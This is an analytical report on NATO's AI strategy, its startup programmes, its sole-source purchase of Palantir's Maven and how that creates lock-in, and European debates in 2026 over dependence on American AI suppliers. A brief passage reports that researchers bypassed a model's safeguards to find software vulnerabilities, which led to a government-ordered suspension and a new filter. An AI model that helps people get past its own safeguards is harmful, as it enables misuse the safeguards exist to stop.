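# NATO, European defense startups and dependence on American AI suppliers

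## What NATO planned for AI from 2021 to 2024

NATO is a military alliance of 32 countries in Europe and North America. Its European members increasingly use AI software from American companies, above all the data-analysis company Palantir, for military planning, intelligence and targeting. European governments disagree about whether a country's armed forces can safely rely on AI owned by companies in an allied country.

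Much of the argument concerns command-and-control software, which commanders use to see the situation, plan, and pass orders to their forces. Critics of the American products want "sovereign" software, whose data, operation and further development a state, or Europe as a whole, can control without a foreign government's consent. People who use the word differ on how much it requires. The German Marshall Fund's *Guidelines for Advancing Transatlantic Defense Tech Collaboration* (2026) splits sovereignty into political, industrial, data, operational and procurement sovereignty, and advises governments to decide which of these they must protect fully and which they can share. The split is useful because a state can have one kind of sovereignty without another. For example, a defense ministry can keep all its data on its own servers and still have to wait for a foreign company to fix or extend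 the program that reads them.

### Who buys what

NATO owns few forces itself. Most soldiers, tanks and aircraft belong to the member countries, and each country's defense ministry buys the software for its own army. NATO mostly buys shared systems for its commands, and the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) handles the purchases and runs the systems. One of these commands, Allied Command Operations (ACO), plans and runs the alliance's operations from its headquarters, SHAPE, in Belgium. The NCIA bought Palantir's Maven Smart System for ACO in 2025.

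NATO and its members therefore decide separately whether to buy any American product. A country that refuses Palantir at home will still encounter its software at NATO headquarters, and NATO's purchase does not oblige any national army to follow. NATO influences national purchases less directly, through common standards and a defense planning process in which members commit to provide particular capabilities.

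### The 2021 strategy

NATO's defense ministers endorsed the alliance's first AI strategy in October 2021, about a year before ChatGPT appeared. The strategy had four aims: to set an example of responsible AI use, to speed up adoption while keeping allies' systems interoperable (able to exchange data and work together), to protect allied AI technology, and to guard against malicious use of AI by others.

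Its core is a set of six principles of responsible use. In the official summary, NATO and its members commit themselves to these for every AI application they develop or consider deploying:

- **Lawfulness.** Development and use must comply with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law.
- **Responsibility and accountability.** Humans carry clear responsibility for what a system does.
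- **Explainability and traceability.** People must be able to understand and review an application, its methods and its sources, with checks at NATO or national level.
- **Reliability.** Each application has a well-defined use, and the owner tests its safety, security and robustness for that use throughout its life.
- **Governability.** Users must be able to notice unintended behavior and to disengage or deactivate the system.
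- **Bias mitigation.** Developers and users take active steps against unintended bias in applications and data.

NATO's principles draw a good deal on American ones. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) notes that they closely resemble five principles the US Defense Department adopted the year before NATO adopted its own. NATO treats them as a baseline that does not change members' existing legal obligations. In October 2022 the ministers set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to put them into practice, and in February 2023 the board began work on a certification standard.

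Two of the six principles are relevant to suppliers, though neither was written with dependence in mind. Explainability gives buyers grounds to demand access to a product's inner workings, which is awkward for companies that keep their code and models secret. Governability requires a way to switch off a system that misbehaves. None of the six principles covers a system that works well until its supplier or the supplier's government restricts it. NATO's passages on security deal with interference, manipulation and sabotage by actors who exploit defects in allied AI. A footnote includes "Big Tech" in the private sector with which NATO wants to cooperate, alongside startups, small firms and investors, and makes no distinction by nationality.

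### What the 2024 revision added

Allied leaders endorsed a revised AI strategy at their Washington summit in July 2024. The obvious reason for the revision was generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, computer code, images and sound. In the published summary, NATO calls it "vital" to use these technologies, where applicable, as soon as possible.

In 2021 NATO said only that national test centers "could support" its ambitions. The revision calls for the main elements of an alliance-wide system for testing and verifying AI, and for growing interoperability between all AI systems in the alliance. It discusses hostile use at greater length and in graver terms, with warnings about disinformation that could affect elections and demoralize armies. NATO also promised particular attention to "non-traditional defence suppliers", meaning companies outside the established arms industry.

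The summary contains very little about reliance on suppliers. The most relevant clause is that cooperation with industry is supposed to help allies "safeguard access to vital components", but the rest of that sentence is about intellectual property and keeping technology from adversaries. NATO also mentions, without elaborating, the governance problems that arise when militaries use products from the civilian market. The summary contains no preference for European over American companies, no limit on how much one supplier may provide, and no requirement that a buyer be able to change supplier.

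NATO released only a summary in July 2024, as Breaking Defense pointed out, so the full text may go further. But it would not be surprising if the full text had the same omission, because the strategy refers throughout to "Allied industry", which includes American companies such as Palantir. NATO has addressed supplier risk elsewhere. Its overview *Innovation and technology*, updated in November 2026, says the communications networks strategy that ministers endorsed in June 2026 covers "risks associated with less reliable vendors", though that phrase probably does not refer to American vendors.

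The interoperability goal may add to dependence, because the quickest way to make many armies' systems work together is for all of them to use the same product. Common technical standards would allow several products but take longer to agree on. The summary does not specify either route. The promised wider supplier base could reduce dependence, and NATO relies largely on two bodies it had already created to build that base.

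### How DIANA works

The Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA) is NATO's program of grants, mentoring and test sites for startups. Allied leaders agreed to launch it in 2021, and it ran its first competitions in 2023. A company goes through it roughly as follows:

1. DIANA publishes a "challenge", a military problem described by the effect wanted and not by a list of equipment. Companies from all 32 member countries may apply with technology that has both civilian and military uses and already works at least in the laboratory.
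2. DIANA selects the winners, who sign an agreement and receive €100,000. NATO DIANA's *DIANA Accelerator Programme* describes this as paid in full before the course begins. DIANA takes no shares in return.
3. For six months each company attends one of 16 accelerators, which offer training and introductions to investors and military users. It can also use more than 200 test centers and compete for extra money to pay for tests.
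4. A second selection admits a few companies to what DIANA now calls Mission Track, worth up to €300,000 more.
5. DIANA's Rapid Adoption Service then offers a route to buyers. Member countries can opt in to a project, pay for a prototype and, if it performs well, buy the product without holding a new competition.

The last step matters most to a small company, because a firm that has won one competition often cannot afford to wait for another. Innovation Origins' *DIANA aims to convert European innovations into military capability* (2025) reports that five such opt-in programs existed by November 2025. DIANA's general counsel, Thomas McSorley, insisted in the article that the €100,000 is a contract, not a grant, because a contract makes the company a NATO supplier from the first day.

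The program has grown quickly at the entrance and hardly at all at the second stage:

| Cohort | Applications | Companies selected | Admitted to second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (selected 2023) | over 1,300 | 44 | 10 |
| 2025 | over 2,600 | 72 | 14 |
| 2026 | over 3,600 | 150 | 15 |

NATO DIANA (2025) gave the figures for the second row in September 2025, and NATO DIANA (2026) gave those for the third row a year later. A company's chance of reaching the second stage has fallen from almost one in four to one in ten.

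The United States is a full participant in DIANA. NATO's *Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA)* states that every member country has a seat on the board. Science|Business counted 24 American companies among the 150 selected for the 2026 cohort, compared with 27 from Britain and 22 from Canada. DIANA gives allied armies more suppliers to choose from, but it was not designed to ensure that those suppliers are European.

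### How the NATO Innovation Fund differs

The NATO Innovation Fund is a €1 billion venture capital fund, to be spent over 15 years. It buys stakes directly in startups, whereas DIANA gives them contracts. It also invests in other technology funds.

According to NATO, 24 members pay into the NATO Innovation Fund: the five Nordic and three Baltic countries, Britain, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria, Italy, Spain, Portugal, Greece and Türkiye. The United States, Canada and France do not. Defense One (2023) noted when the fund opened that it cannot invest in companies headquartered in the United States or Canada.

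In effect, the fund is European, although it carries NATO's name. It gives priority to companies that have been through DIANA and have their headquarters in a participating country. Its investment in a company does not commit any army to buy from that company.

### A grant beside what a company needs

A company that passes both DIANA stages receives €400,000. If an engineer costs €100,000 a year with overheads, the money covers four engineers for one year. Developing command-and-control software takes far more people, working for years before a ministry signs a large contract.

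Investors supply the rest of the startups' funding. The German Marshall Fund mentions European defense technology companies with valuations above $1 billion. A company valued at $1 billion that sold a tenth of its shares to new investors would raise $100 million, roughly 200 times what DIANA pays its most successful participants.

If all 15 Mission Track companies draw the full amount, DIANA will pay the 2026 cohort about €19.5 million, excluding money for testing. The Innovation Fund is larger, but €1 billion over 15 years averages less than €70 million a year. By comparison, investors put nearly $9 billion into European defense technology companies in 2025, with over a third of it coming from Americans, and American defense startups raised $14.2 billion that year. Neither DIANA nor the fund could finance a European competitor to Palantir, and it would be unfair to judge them by that standard,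 but they can plausibly help a small company reach its first military customer.

### Do the programs lead to purchases?

The evidence is thin, and most of it comes from DIANA. In February 2026 NATO (2026) stated that allies had adopted, or tested in operational settings, the technologies of more than 25 participating companies, a little over a fifth of the 116 companies in the first two cohorts. NATO gives no separate number for purchases, and a trial may not lead to one.

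McSorley told Innovation Origins that participants' defense revenue had risen by 29% in a year, and that several companies from the first group had won major contracts or opened new production facilities. One had received money from the Innovation Fund. The revenue figure is encouraging, but European governments were raising their defense budgets at the time, and without a comparison group of similar companies nobody can tell how much of the growth DIANA caused.

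Participants seem to value the introductions more than the money. Julian Fernandez, chief executive of the Spanish satellite company Fossa Systems, told Science|Business in December 2025 that DIANA gives a company access to NATO, but that "there's a big process once you're inside" before it does any real business. The Norwegian testing company Testnor hoped for a "door opener" and the credibility of having passed NATO's vetting. Both companies were speaking at the start of the program, so they were describing expectations rather than results.

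Critics complain that too few new technologies have reached military users. James Appathurai, then DIANA's interim head, responded in DSEI Gateway's *NATO DIANA* (2025). He said participants had signed various contracts with governments, and large defense contractors had acquired some companies or begun working with them. Lobster Robotics, for example, sold autonomous undersea vehicles to the Dutch defense ministry after its time in DIANA. Appathurai also said he would judge his own success partly by whether contracts came faster, which comes close to conceding the critics' point.

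In 2024 DIANA awarded companies about €11.4 million, including test funding, and had total expenses of €24.5 million. NATO's *IBAN Audit Report on the 2024 Financial Statements* (2025) gives the accounts a clean opinion but criticizes DIANA for paying the money in advance and never asking for financial reports on how companies spent it. For test funding, the companies' own invoices were the only proof. DIANA replied that it closely tracks each company's participation and technical progress, and that the first €100,000 mostly covers the cost of taking part. It agreed to require financial reports in future. The auditors did not examine whether anyone bought the companies' products.

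NATO's broader response has been to make buying easier for its members, though each still decides whether to buy. At the Hague summit in June 2025, leaders endorsed a plan to bring new technology into allied forces within 24 months. At the Ankara summit in July 2026, they added help for new suppliers in finding factory space and a public list of the capabilities allies need. NATO also began a pilot catalogue of products ready for purchase.

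In July 2026 DIANA chose ten companies for a challenge on military decision-making, its most direct work on command-and-control software (NATO DIANA, 2026). Each company receives €100,000 and must give a demonstration by December. The companies are to add planning and analysis tools to NATO's version of Palantir's Maven software, which Colonel Arnel David, who directs Task Force Maven at SHAPE, praised as an "open and extensible platform". That openness gives them a real opportunity, but it also means that these members of the wider supplier base currently depend on Palantir's software to reach NATO's headquarters.

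## NATO's purchase and use of Palantir's Maven, 2025 to 2026

On March 25, 2025, the NCIA and Palantir finalized the purchase of Maven Smart System NATO (MSS NATO), the alliance's version of Palantir's software for combining military data and supporting planning and targeting. DIANA's ten companies are adding their tools to this software. NATO had set out its requirement in about September 2024, and NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) describes the purchase as one of the fastest in NATO's history. NATO announced the deal on April 14 and expected ACO to start using the system within 30 days.

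NATO did not disclose the price, and other Maven contracts give only a rough idea of it. Poland signed a five-year contract for about $300 million in November 2026, according to Großwald's *Poland Signs a Five-Year Contract With Palantir for the Maven Smart System* (2026). The US Army's 2024 five-year contract started at $480 million, and its ceiling later rose to almost $1.3 billion. Fox and Lion's *Palantir Says NATO Maven AI Has No Kill Switch After Starlink* (2026) gives €480 million for NATO's contract, but this seems to be a confusion with the US Army's $480 million.

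### Why NATO held no competition

The allies agreed to buy Maven through sole-source procurement, meaning from one chosen supplier without a competition. A SHAPE representative confirmed this to the defense publisher Janes, as reported by Rozouvan in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*, and added that Maven was already "active and proven across nine different NATO nations". NATO appears not to have published a formal justification, so speed and existing use are the best available explanation.

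Outsiders cannot check the figure of nine countries. SHAPE did not name them or explain whether whole armed forces or single headquarters used the software. Palantir does not disclose its European clients or what they buy. *'A new kind of power'* (Brommersma and Cadwalladr, 2026) reports that Palantir does business with national governments in at least 11 European countries, but that count includes police forces and covers all of the company's products.

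Palantir could deliver Maven so quickly partly because the US military already used it every day. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to build software that would spot objects in surveillance video. Google, the first contractor, left in 2018 after its employees protested. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* describes the Maven Smart System as a 2021 spin-off meant to combine databases that the US military had kept apart. Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, reported that the 2024 contract opened the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations.

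### From a satellite image to a decision

A July 2026 article in The Times, translated by the Russian state outlet ИноСМИ, used the hypothetical example of Russia moving part of its 76th Guards Air Assault Division closer to Estonia. NATO has not published a full account of how Maven would handle such a case, but its officers have described most of the stages.

When a commercial satellite photographs a column of vehicles, the image enters one of NATO's existing intelligence systems. By May 2026, 15 such systems fed data into Maven. Each item carries labels for its classification and permitted use. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the AI chief of Task Force Maven, the small SHAPE team that runs the program, gave an example in SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. If a country supplies an image on condition that nobody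 uses it for targeting, a tag keeps that image out of the targeting screens.

Next, a machine-learning model trained on many labeled images marks shapes that resemble military vehicles. The NCIA lists machine learning among MSS NATO's tools for intelligence and targeting. NATO has not disclosed which detection models it uses, whether they run inside Maven or in the systems that feed it, or how often they are wrong.

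The marked shapes are of little use until the software connects them with NATO's other data. It does this through an ontology, a shared map of what the items in the data are (units, places, weapons) and how they relate. Colonel Arnel David explained in NITECH, the NCIA's magazine, that the ontology classifies a "jet", for instance, as an air platform with particular weapon systems. In the Estonian case, one country's database might list the vehicles by model name and another's by a numerical code. The ontology would assign both entries to one type of object, with a location, a time and a link to the parent division. An officer could then search all the connected systems at once for every vehicle of that division seen near the border since Monday. Maven also records each item's lineage, meaning where it came from, which application changed it, and when.

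Language models let staff ask such questions in ordinary sentences and get summaries back. SHAPE has named models from the French company Mistral AI and the American company Meta, and plans to add others. It has not published which versions it uses, or for which tasks. Language models sometimes produce convincing false statements, so it matters that an officer who doubts a summary can use the lineage record to trace it back to the original image. Officers may not have time to do that in a crisis.

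The results appear on a map beside NATO's own forces. According to The Times, Maven would alert officers to weak points in the alliance's defenses and suggest which units to move. David also described a "digital twin", a simulated battlefield on which commanders can test a decision before making it.

A person then decides, but how much that person does depends on how the customer sets up the software. Company representatives told Rozouvan (*Special Report*) in May 2026 that parts of Palantir's platform can run automatically until an operator approves a target, after which the system links the sensor to the weapon. NATO's 2021 principles make humans responsible for what a system does, but NATO has not published the rules on when a person must approve a step in Maven. Lubecke told SIGNAL Media that machines must pass data directly to one another, with people involved only when necessary. An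 approved target would normally go to a member country's forces.

### What NATO controls

NATO staff operate the alliance's copy of Maven on its own servers in its own data center. By contrast, Major General John Phillips, communications director at US European Command, the American headquarters in Stuttgart, complained in AFCEA's *Finland Reaches Milestone With NATO* that the command's Maven does its computing in Ohio and stores its data in Pennsylvania, so every query crosses the Atlantic.

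David told SIGNAL Media that NATO has "full sovereignty" over the system, by which he meant that NATO owns all its data, hosts the software and controls every update. Fiona Bradley of Palantir went further and said that the alliance owns all the MSS NATO software. The contract is not public, so outsiders cannot check what this ownership includes. Palantir sells the same underlying product to the Pentagon and to Poland, so NATO is unlikely to own the core source code. More plausibly, NATO has a license to run its copy and owns the data and the applications its staff write.

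Control over updates probably has a similar limit. NATO can decide whether and when to install a new version, but if the core program has a fault, NATO presumably needs Palantir to write the fix. *Palantir vows NATO AI system has no ‘kill switch’ after Starlink row* (Euronews, October 2026) covers Palantir's assurance that the system has no "kill switch". Because NATO hosts the software, the assurance is believable with regard to a remote shutdown, but it does not cover the possibility that Palantir stops supplying fixes.

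Three layers of the system are therefore under different degrees of control:

| Layer | Who supplies it | Who can change it | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core platform | Palantir | Palantir writes updates, NATO decides on installing them | License terms, access to source code |
| Language models | Mistral AI, Meta, others planned | NATO can add or replace models | Versions, tasks, error rates |
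| Data and applications | NATO, its members and outside companies | NATO staff, with help from Palantir engineers | Terms for moving them to another platform |

### From first exercise to full capability

NATO first used Maven in an exercise in May 2025, about two months after the purchase. Its staff also planned to demonstrate the software that spring at the alliance's annual interoperability trials, but an official said they would not formally test it alongside other products for technical reasons. In August more than 100 people trained on Maven at NATO's exercise center in Stavanger, Norway, in separate courses for ordinary users and developers. David said then that the autumn exercise Steadfast Duel would be ACO's "first real test" of the software (Joint Warfare Centre, 2025). Steadfast Duel was the first NATO exercise to train all three joint force commands at once. These commands, in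 Brunssum, Naples and Norfolk, would direct large operations under SHAPE.

NATO installed Maven more slowly than the exercise schedule might suggest. By March 2026 SHAPE and Brunssum had the software, and Norfolk was due to receive it in April or May. Vice Admiral James Morley, Norfolk's deputy commander, told Rozouvan in *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System* that NATO was "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". A NATO corps headquarters in Italy had held a Maven course in January, where staff worked with older NATO tools and with SitaWare, a command-and-control product from the Danish company Systematic (NRDC-ITA, 2026).

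MSS NATO reached what SHAPE calls full technical operational capability on June 22, 2026. Four days later the NCIA confirmed in a letter that the system met all of ACO's requirements. NATO's Security Accreditation Board also approved it for the alliance's classified network, so staff can use it in real missions as well as exercises. Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) mentions further introduction across ACO's subordinate headquarters as a next step, so the declaration did not mean that every headquarters had Maven. NATO's announcement left out Palantir's name, which The Times attributed to many allies' discomfort with relying on the company.

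David counted just under 50 applications in May and more than 50 at the end of June. NATO personnel write many of the applications themselves with Palantir's tools. SIGNAL Media later reported more than 10,000 users.

### How each application raises the cost of leaving

Those applications are a large part of Maven's value to NATO, but they also create lock-in, meaning that changing supplier would take so much time or money, or lose so much capability, that the customer stays. An application built on Maven relies on Maven's ontology to define its data, on Maven's permissions to control who can see it, and on Palantir's programming tools. Changing platforms would require rebuilding or adapting each application.

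If moving each application took three developers two months, 50 applications would take 300 developer-months, which a team of 25 could finish in a year. With 500 applications, the same team would need ten years. These figures are invented, but growth on this scale is possible. In AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*, David predicted "hundreds of builders" by the end of 2026. The applications may also depend on one another. If a planning tool takes its supply figures from a logistics tool, NATO would have to move both together or build a temporary connection between them.

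Replacing Maven would also require NATO to reconnect 15 or more source systems and obtain a new security accreditation. Two days of retraining for each of 10,000 users would take 20,000 working days. NATO would also lose a benefit that David praised in NITECH, the ability to exchange code and finished applications with American commands that use Maven. On a smaller scale, firms from France, Germany, Finland and Britain that have already connected products to the platform would have to adapt them to its successor.

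Some of NATO's choices limit the lock-in. The security labels follow NATO standards, so they could stay with the data on another platform. The language models are fairly easy to replace, and the older planning tools are still in use. NATO also has its own development platform, the NATO Software Factory, which serves over 200 application teams according to NCIA's *NATO Software Factory revalidated as trusted platform for secure digital delivery*. Applications that NATO builds there, with their own connections to the data, should be easier to keep if it leaves Maven. Building them would take more effort at the start, though, and Maven appeals to a busy headquarters mostly because it saves this effort.

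### The case for buying Maven

Admiral Pierre Vandier, the French officer who leads Allied Command Transformation, which prepares NATO's future capabilities, said in May 2026 that no competitor could deliver as fast as Palantir. His view carries some weight because France has chosen to develop its own system, Arcadia. Noah Sylvia, a researcher at the British defense institute RUSI, called a six-month purchase "insane by defence standards" in RUSI's *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025), because buying, certifying and deploying software normally takes years, and by then it is typically out of date. Lubecke pointed out that NATO's effort to connect national networks through common standards, which grew out of problems in Afghanistan, had made only incremental progress in a decade.

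General Alexus Grynkewich, the American who commands NATO's Allied Command Operations, said he had yet to find anything that combined such diverse data as flexibly as Maven, according to a November 2026 Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post as *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*. Some government and military officials told Reuters that Europe has no exact equivalent in scale, deployment and operational experience.

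Maven's lead is clearest in experience. Reuters reports that Ukraine has used it widely against Russia, and that the Pentagon adopted it as its core military software and used it in the 2026 war with Iran. AFCEA cites reports that it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of that war. In a project separate from Maven, Ukraine also works with Palantir on a "Dataroom" where Ukrainian companies train their algorithms (Gosselin-Malo, 2026, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*).

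Together, these points make a serious argument for Maven. If Russia might attack within a few years, a system that works now protects the alliance while a European replacement is still being developed. American forces would probably do much of the fighting, and their commands already use Maven. A commander who turned it down for the sake of independence would accept a weaker defense in the meantime, with no guarantee that the replacement would arrive on time.

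### What NATO has measured

The published figures mostly describe the rollout: six months to buy the system, 15 connected sources, about 50 applications, and over 10,000 users. They are evidence that NATO can install Maven and that people log in, but not that its plans have improved. The Times wrote that Maven cuts reaction times from hours to minutes, which would be a major gain, but NATO has published no test comparing similar staffs on the same task with and without it. NATO also has not published detection errors or the requirements that the system met in June 2026.

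The remaining evidence is testimony. Grynkewich and David know the system well, but David's job is to make the program succeed. Morley's remark about the foothills, made a year after the purchase, suggests that even well-placed users were still learning what Maven could do. The American record is better evidence that it can work in combat. However, a count of targets measures pace but not how many of the targets were correct, and American commands do not have to combine data from 32 countries with different sharing rules, as NATO does.

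The lack of a competition weakens the comparative claims most. NATO invited no other supplier to show what it could do, so the purchase is not evidence that no rival existed. A European supplier existed for part of the task. In 2024 the NCIA signed a contract with Systematic for SitaWare, a land command system, and in June 2025 it declared the system's first stage ready for use, according to Defence Industry Europe's *NATO and Systematic achieve Initial Operating Capability*. SitaWare was not a proven substitute for everything Maven does, and Vandier may well be right about speed. But he spoke in May 2026, after Palantir had had a year to connect its product to NATO's systems, and Grynkewich took command only in July 2025, after the purchase.

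A full competition might have delayed the system by years, but NATO could have held a shorter trial, giving several suppliers the same sample data and a few weeks to produce a usable picture of the battlefield. It could still do so. France tested Arcadia during a NATO exercise in May 2026, and staffs could use such exercises to try two systems on the same problem.

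## How European governments divided over American AI in 2026

European governments disagreed in 2026 about how far an army can rely on Palantir's software when the company has to obey the American government. They rarely disputed that the software works. The Trump administration's threats to take Greenland sharpened the disagreement, as did a US order in June to cut off foreign users from the newest AI models of the American company Anthropic.

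### Greenland and the order to Anthropic

The United States, Denmark's most powerful ally, threatened to annex Greenland, a self-governing part of the Kingdom of Denmark. *NATO's digital arsenal*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, lists this threat alongside American tariffs on Europe that ignored existing commitments and the suspension of intelligence and military aid to Ukraine in March 2025. Although none of these actions were about software, they made it easier to imagine Washington using software as leverage.

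On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government directed the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

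The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic objected that weaker models on the market could find the same ones, but it trained a new filter to block the technique. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government let a set of American organizations have Mythos 5 back on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access on July 1. Most users had gone without the models for almost three weeks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had used the time to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

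Neither Anthropic nor Fortune named a military user who lost access. Some may have, since the order, as Anthropic described it, made no exception for allied governments. But an army is unlikely to have depended on a model that was three days old, and only a few partners had Mythos 5 for defensive cybersecurity.

The order was not aimed at Europe, so it is weak evidence that Washington would cut off a NATO headquarters. It is better evidence of how quickly a cutoff could happen. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and announced the same day that it disagreed but was complying. Palantir has given an assurance that NATO's Maven has no kill switch, but this concerns the company's product and intentions and would not protect a customer from a legal order to Palantir.

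### Could the US government read the data?

Dependence on an American supplier carries at least four risks. Two safeguards, customer-controlled servers and encryption keys that only the customer holds, come up constantly in the debate. They greatly reduce some of these risks but barely reduce others.

The best-known risk is that the American government could read a European army's data. Most of the worry is about the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that lets American authorities order providers to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", even when the data are on a server abroad. Congress passed it while Microsoft was fighting a warrant for emails stored in Ireland. The act is poorly suited to tracking an ally's troop movements, because investigators need a warrant or a similar order, normally in a criminal case, and the provider can sometimes challenge it. An intelligence service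 would more likely use other legal powers or hacking.

Suppose a Dutch brigade stores records of its positions in an American company's cloud. If the company holds the encryption keys, it can decrypt the files and hand them over to US authorities. If only the army holds the keys, the company can hand over only encrypted files, and the CLOUD Act does not oblige it to decrypt them. However, software such as Maven has to search and combine the data, which normally requires decrypting it in the computer's memory. If the supplier owns that computer, the army's keys protect the data much less during processing than in storage.

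Running the software on the army's own servers, as NATO does, closes most of this gap. The supplier then has nothing to hand over, unless data leave the building (in error reports, for example) or the supplier's engineers have accounts on the system. Those engineers are probably the main remaining weakness, because neither local servers nor keys can stop people with authorized access from reading what is on the screen. Chatham House's *For NATO’s collective defence, Europe must lead on data sharing* (2025) treats some fears about American technology as real and others as alarmist. The fear of data being read in bulk from a well-run local server seems closer to alarmist.

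### What would a cutoff stop?

A language model that runs on the supplier's computers stops working immediately when access is cut off, as Fable 5 did. Programs on the army's own servers and models whose files it has downloaded keep running, but they no longer receive the supplier's fixes. Users might notice little in the first week. Over the following months, connections to other systems would fail as those systems changed, and newly discovered security holes would stay open, until the army had to take the software off its classified network. Running software locally therefore gives the army time, perhaps enough for a short war but probably not enough to build a replacement. Holding the encryption keys does not reduce this risk.

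Washington can also forbid a particular use of a working product. Britain and France gave Ukraine their European-built Storm Shadow/SCALP cruise missiles, but Ukraine could not at first fire them at targets inside Russia's recognized borders. According to ECFR, this use needed Washington's approval because the mission-planning software and data fell under the American arms-export rules known as ITAR. A license or export permit could similarly restrict how a customer uses command-and-control software.

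European software would not remove every danger of this kind, because targeting systems also depend on data. Armies that get their satellite images and intercepts from the United States could lose them regardless of which company wrote the software.

### One supplier's price and terms

Lock-in lets a supplier raise its price when a contract comes up for renewal, up to the point where leaving becomes cheaper than staying. Keeping the data at home helps a little because the army can take them to a competitor, but it would still have to bear the other costs of moving.

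Admiral Pierre Vandier sees no real competitor to Palantir at present. The Wald Brief's *Can Europe Escape Palantir?* quotes him as saying that Europeans are in "a race" to offer something relevant within months or years. He treats reliance on a single supplier as a separate problem from Europe's lack of an equivalent product, and one that NATO can reduce sooner by pushing companies toward interoperable systems so that countries can switch between them.

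Switching suppliers would restrain prices even if all the companies were American, but it would not protect anyone from a US government order that covered all of them. ECFR also warns that interoperability can increase dependence if it rests on American standards, as with the Government Reference Architecture, new American software for operating drones of different makes. The software is nominally open source, but the US Air Force manages its updates and distribution, and European manufacturers told ECFR that they cannot see substantial parts of the code. ECFR wants all participating governments to have access to the source code of shared systems, and a multinational authority to certify and distribute it. That would address both the price and the American veto, but either Washington would have to agree or Europe would have to pay for a parallel system.

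### Different rules for military AI

ICDS (2026), an Estonian defense think tank, argued in a November brief that American policy has moved away from the principles behind NATO's AI strategy. European governments had assumed that American AI-enabled weapons would keep complying with those principles. But under the second Trump administration, a presidential memorandum calls for faster military adoption of the most advanced models, and the Pentagon's new AI strategy puts speed ahead of regulatory limits. ICDS contrasts this with a European emphasis on safety, transparency and accountability.

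The divergence could reach a European headquarters through Palantir's software. If the Pentagon asked for fewer approval steps before a strike, Palantir might design its standard version that way. European customers would then have to accept the change, reverse it in the settings or pay for their own version. Local servers and keys do not help, because they do not change how the program behaves. Control over updates helps somewhat, since a customer can refuse a version it dislikes, but it may then miss the security fixes in that version.

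ICDS concludes that European allies need to be able to use military AI, including advanced models, without the United States, and should build an entire European AI ecosystem, a much larger project than replacing Palantir. Policy documents are good evidence of what the Pentagon wants, but the case for such an expensive project would be stronger with examples of products that had changed in ways European armies could not accept.

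### Who refused, who left and who bought

In October 2026, a consortium of European journalists led by the Dutch investigative outlet Follow the Money estimated that Palantir's contracts in Europe were worth at least €1.4 billion, after months of piecing them together country by country (VSquare, *European Countries Spend at Least €1.4 Billion on ‘Dangerous’ Palantir*, 2026). *Armies, healthcare systems and intelligence services* (Grasso, 2026) shows that the total includes health systems and intelligence services as well as armies, which makes it a poor measure of military dependence. The total is also probably weighted towards Britain, where Brommersma and Cadwalladr put the value of contracts at nearly £1 billion. That would be most of the total if the consortium counted British contracts in the same way.

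Switzerland has rejected Palantir most often. Global Justice Now's *No place for Palantir in a democratic Europe!* (2026), an open letter from campaign groups, cites at least nine rejected bids, and Brommersma and Cadwalladr report that the Swiss military repeatedly turned down the company's software on national security grounds. Refusing is easier for Switzerland because it is outside NATO and its officers do not have to work in the alliance's headquarters. The campaigners object to dependence and lock-in, and also to Palantir's own conduct, including its work for American immigration enforcement and the Israeli military. Choosing another American supplier might satisfy the objections to Palantir but would not end dependence on the United States.

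**Denmark** was in advanced talks on a major purchase of Palantir technology but dropped it because of Trump's threats against Greenland, according to Brommersma and Cadwalladr. This decision has the most direct link to American foreign policy of them all.

**Germany's** armed forces had no plans to give Palantir contracts, their cyber chief, Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, told the newspaper Handelsblatt in April 2026. *Palantir's Grip on Europe Could Be Deadly, Here Is Why* quotes him as saying it was "simply inconceivable at the moment to grant industry staff access to the national database". Keeping the data on a server in Germany would not have resolved that objection, because it concerned staff access. Taken literally, it applies to any company's staff, so a European supplier would also need to work without such access or persuade the military to trust its employees. Within weeks, Germany's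 domestic intelligence agency chose the French company ChapsVision for large-scale data analysis.

**France's** domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, switched to ChapsVision in June, six months after renewing its Palantir contract, according to The Next Web's *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival*. The quick reversal suggests that the renewal was a stopgap or that the politics had changed. The French army also had doubts about Maven. General Patrick Justel, its deputy chief of staff, asked whether France should "adopt Maven blindly", according to AFCEA.

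**The Netherlands** uses some Palantir software. In May its parliament called for a European alternative within two years, and the government has adopted that aim. Derk Boswijk, the minister responsible for arms purchases, told Reuters that Europe has plenty of knowledge but that it is "very fragmented", and he expects to combine Dutch and other European suppliers, The Jerusalem Post reported. Using Palantir in the meantime avoids a gap in capability, but the ministry will have to keep to its timetable after political attention has passed.

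Spain signed a €16.5 million contract with Palantir in 2023. In June 2026, Euronews (2026) still found little or no large-scale public opposition there. By October, the government was declining to renew the contract, its only one with the company, and promising a local alternative. Global Justice Now says Spain has also banned state companies from signing new contracts with Palantir.

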